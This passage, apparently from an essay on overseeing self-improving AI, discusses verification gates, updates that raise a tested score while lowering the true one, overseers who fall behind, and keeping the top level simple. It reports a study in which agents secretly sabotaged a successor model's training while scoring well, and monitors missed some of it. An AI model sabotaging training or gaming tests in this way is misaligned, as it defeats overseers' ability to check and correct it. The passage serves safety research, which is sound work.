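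The theorem is a bigger problem for progress than for safety. A gate can avoid every bad update by rejecting anything it can't verify, but its owner has to accept that it will also reject some good ones. Moser and colleagues also show that exhaustive testing works if each test has a time limit and the number of proposals is finite, but it covers only the score within that limit. They construct a series of updates that each raise the tested score but lower the true score. For example, if the clinic's test covers only the first ten messages of a conversation, each new version could handle those slightly better and the eleventh slightly worse.

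A human authority could notice this, but may stop understanding what it approves. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) notes that human feedback may become less informative as models approach or exceed human ability. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that fixed, human-designed improvement loops also limit how well agents adapt. Asking the system to explain itself may not be enough. According to *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), a system that can at first analyse itself completely may lose that ability as it becomes more complex.

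Pu and colleagues describe a test in which agents secretly sabotaged the training of a successor model while still performing well on the assigned task. Monitors caught more of the sabotage when they could read the agents' reasoning, but still missed some attacks. Adding more AI reviewers has limited benefit because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

An overseer that falls behind could be upgraded, but the old overseer would have to approve a new one whose judgements it can't fully check, much like the agent in the Löbian problem. People can measure some of this risk by running the old and new evaluators on the same saved versions of the system whenever an evaluator changes, as Pu and colleagues recommend. If the two disagree, people can investigate before the new one takes over. But even if they agree, the new evaluator may still misjudge future versions.

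The alternative is to keep the top level simple and slow. A commenter on Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* would prefer research that assumes a "fixed meta level", because good properties might then be easier to establish. The rest of the system can still become very capable. Slower development would also give overseers more time. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

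An authority can still refuse an update it no longer understands. The clinic's medical director can keep the old training procedure until the vendor has tested the versions of the system that the new one produces, even if she can't follow the new procedure's mathematics. Her power to refuse protects patients only if she uses it, and the clinic gives up more by refusing as the updates become more useful.
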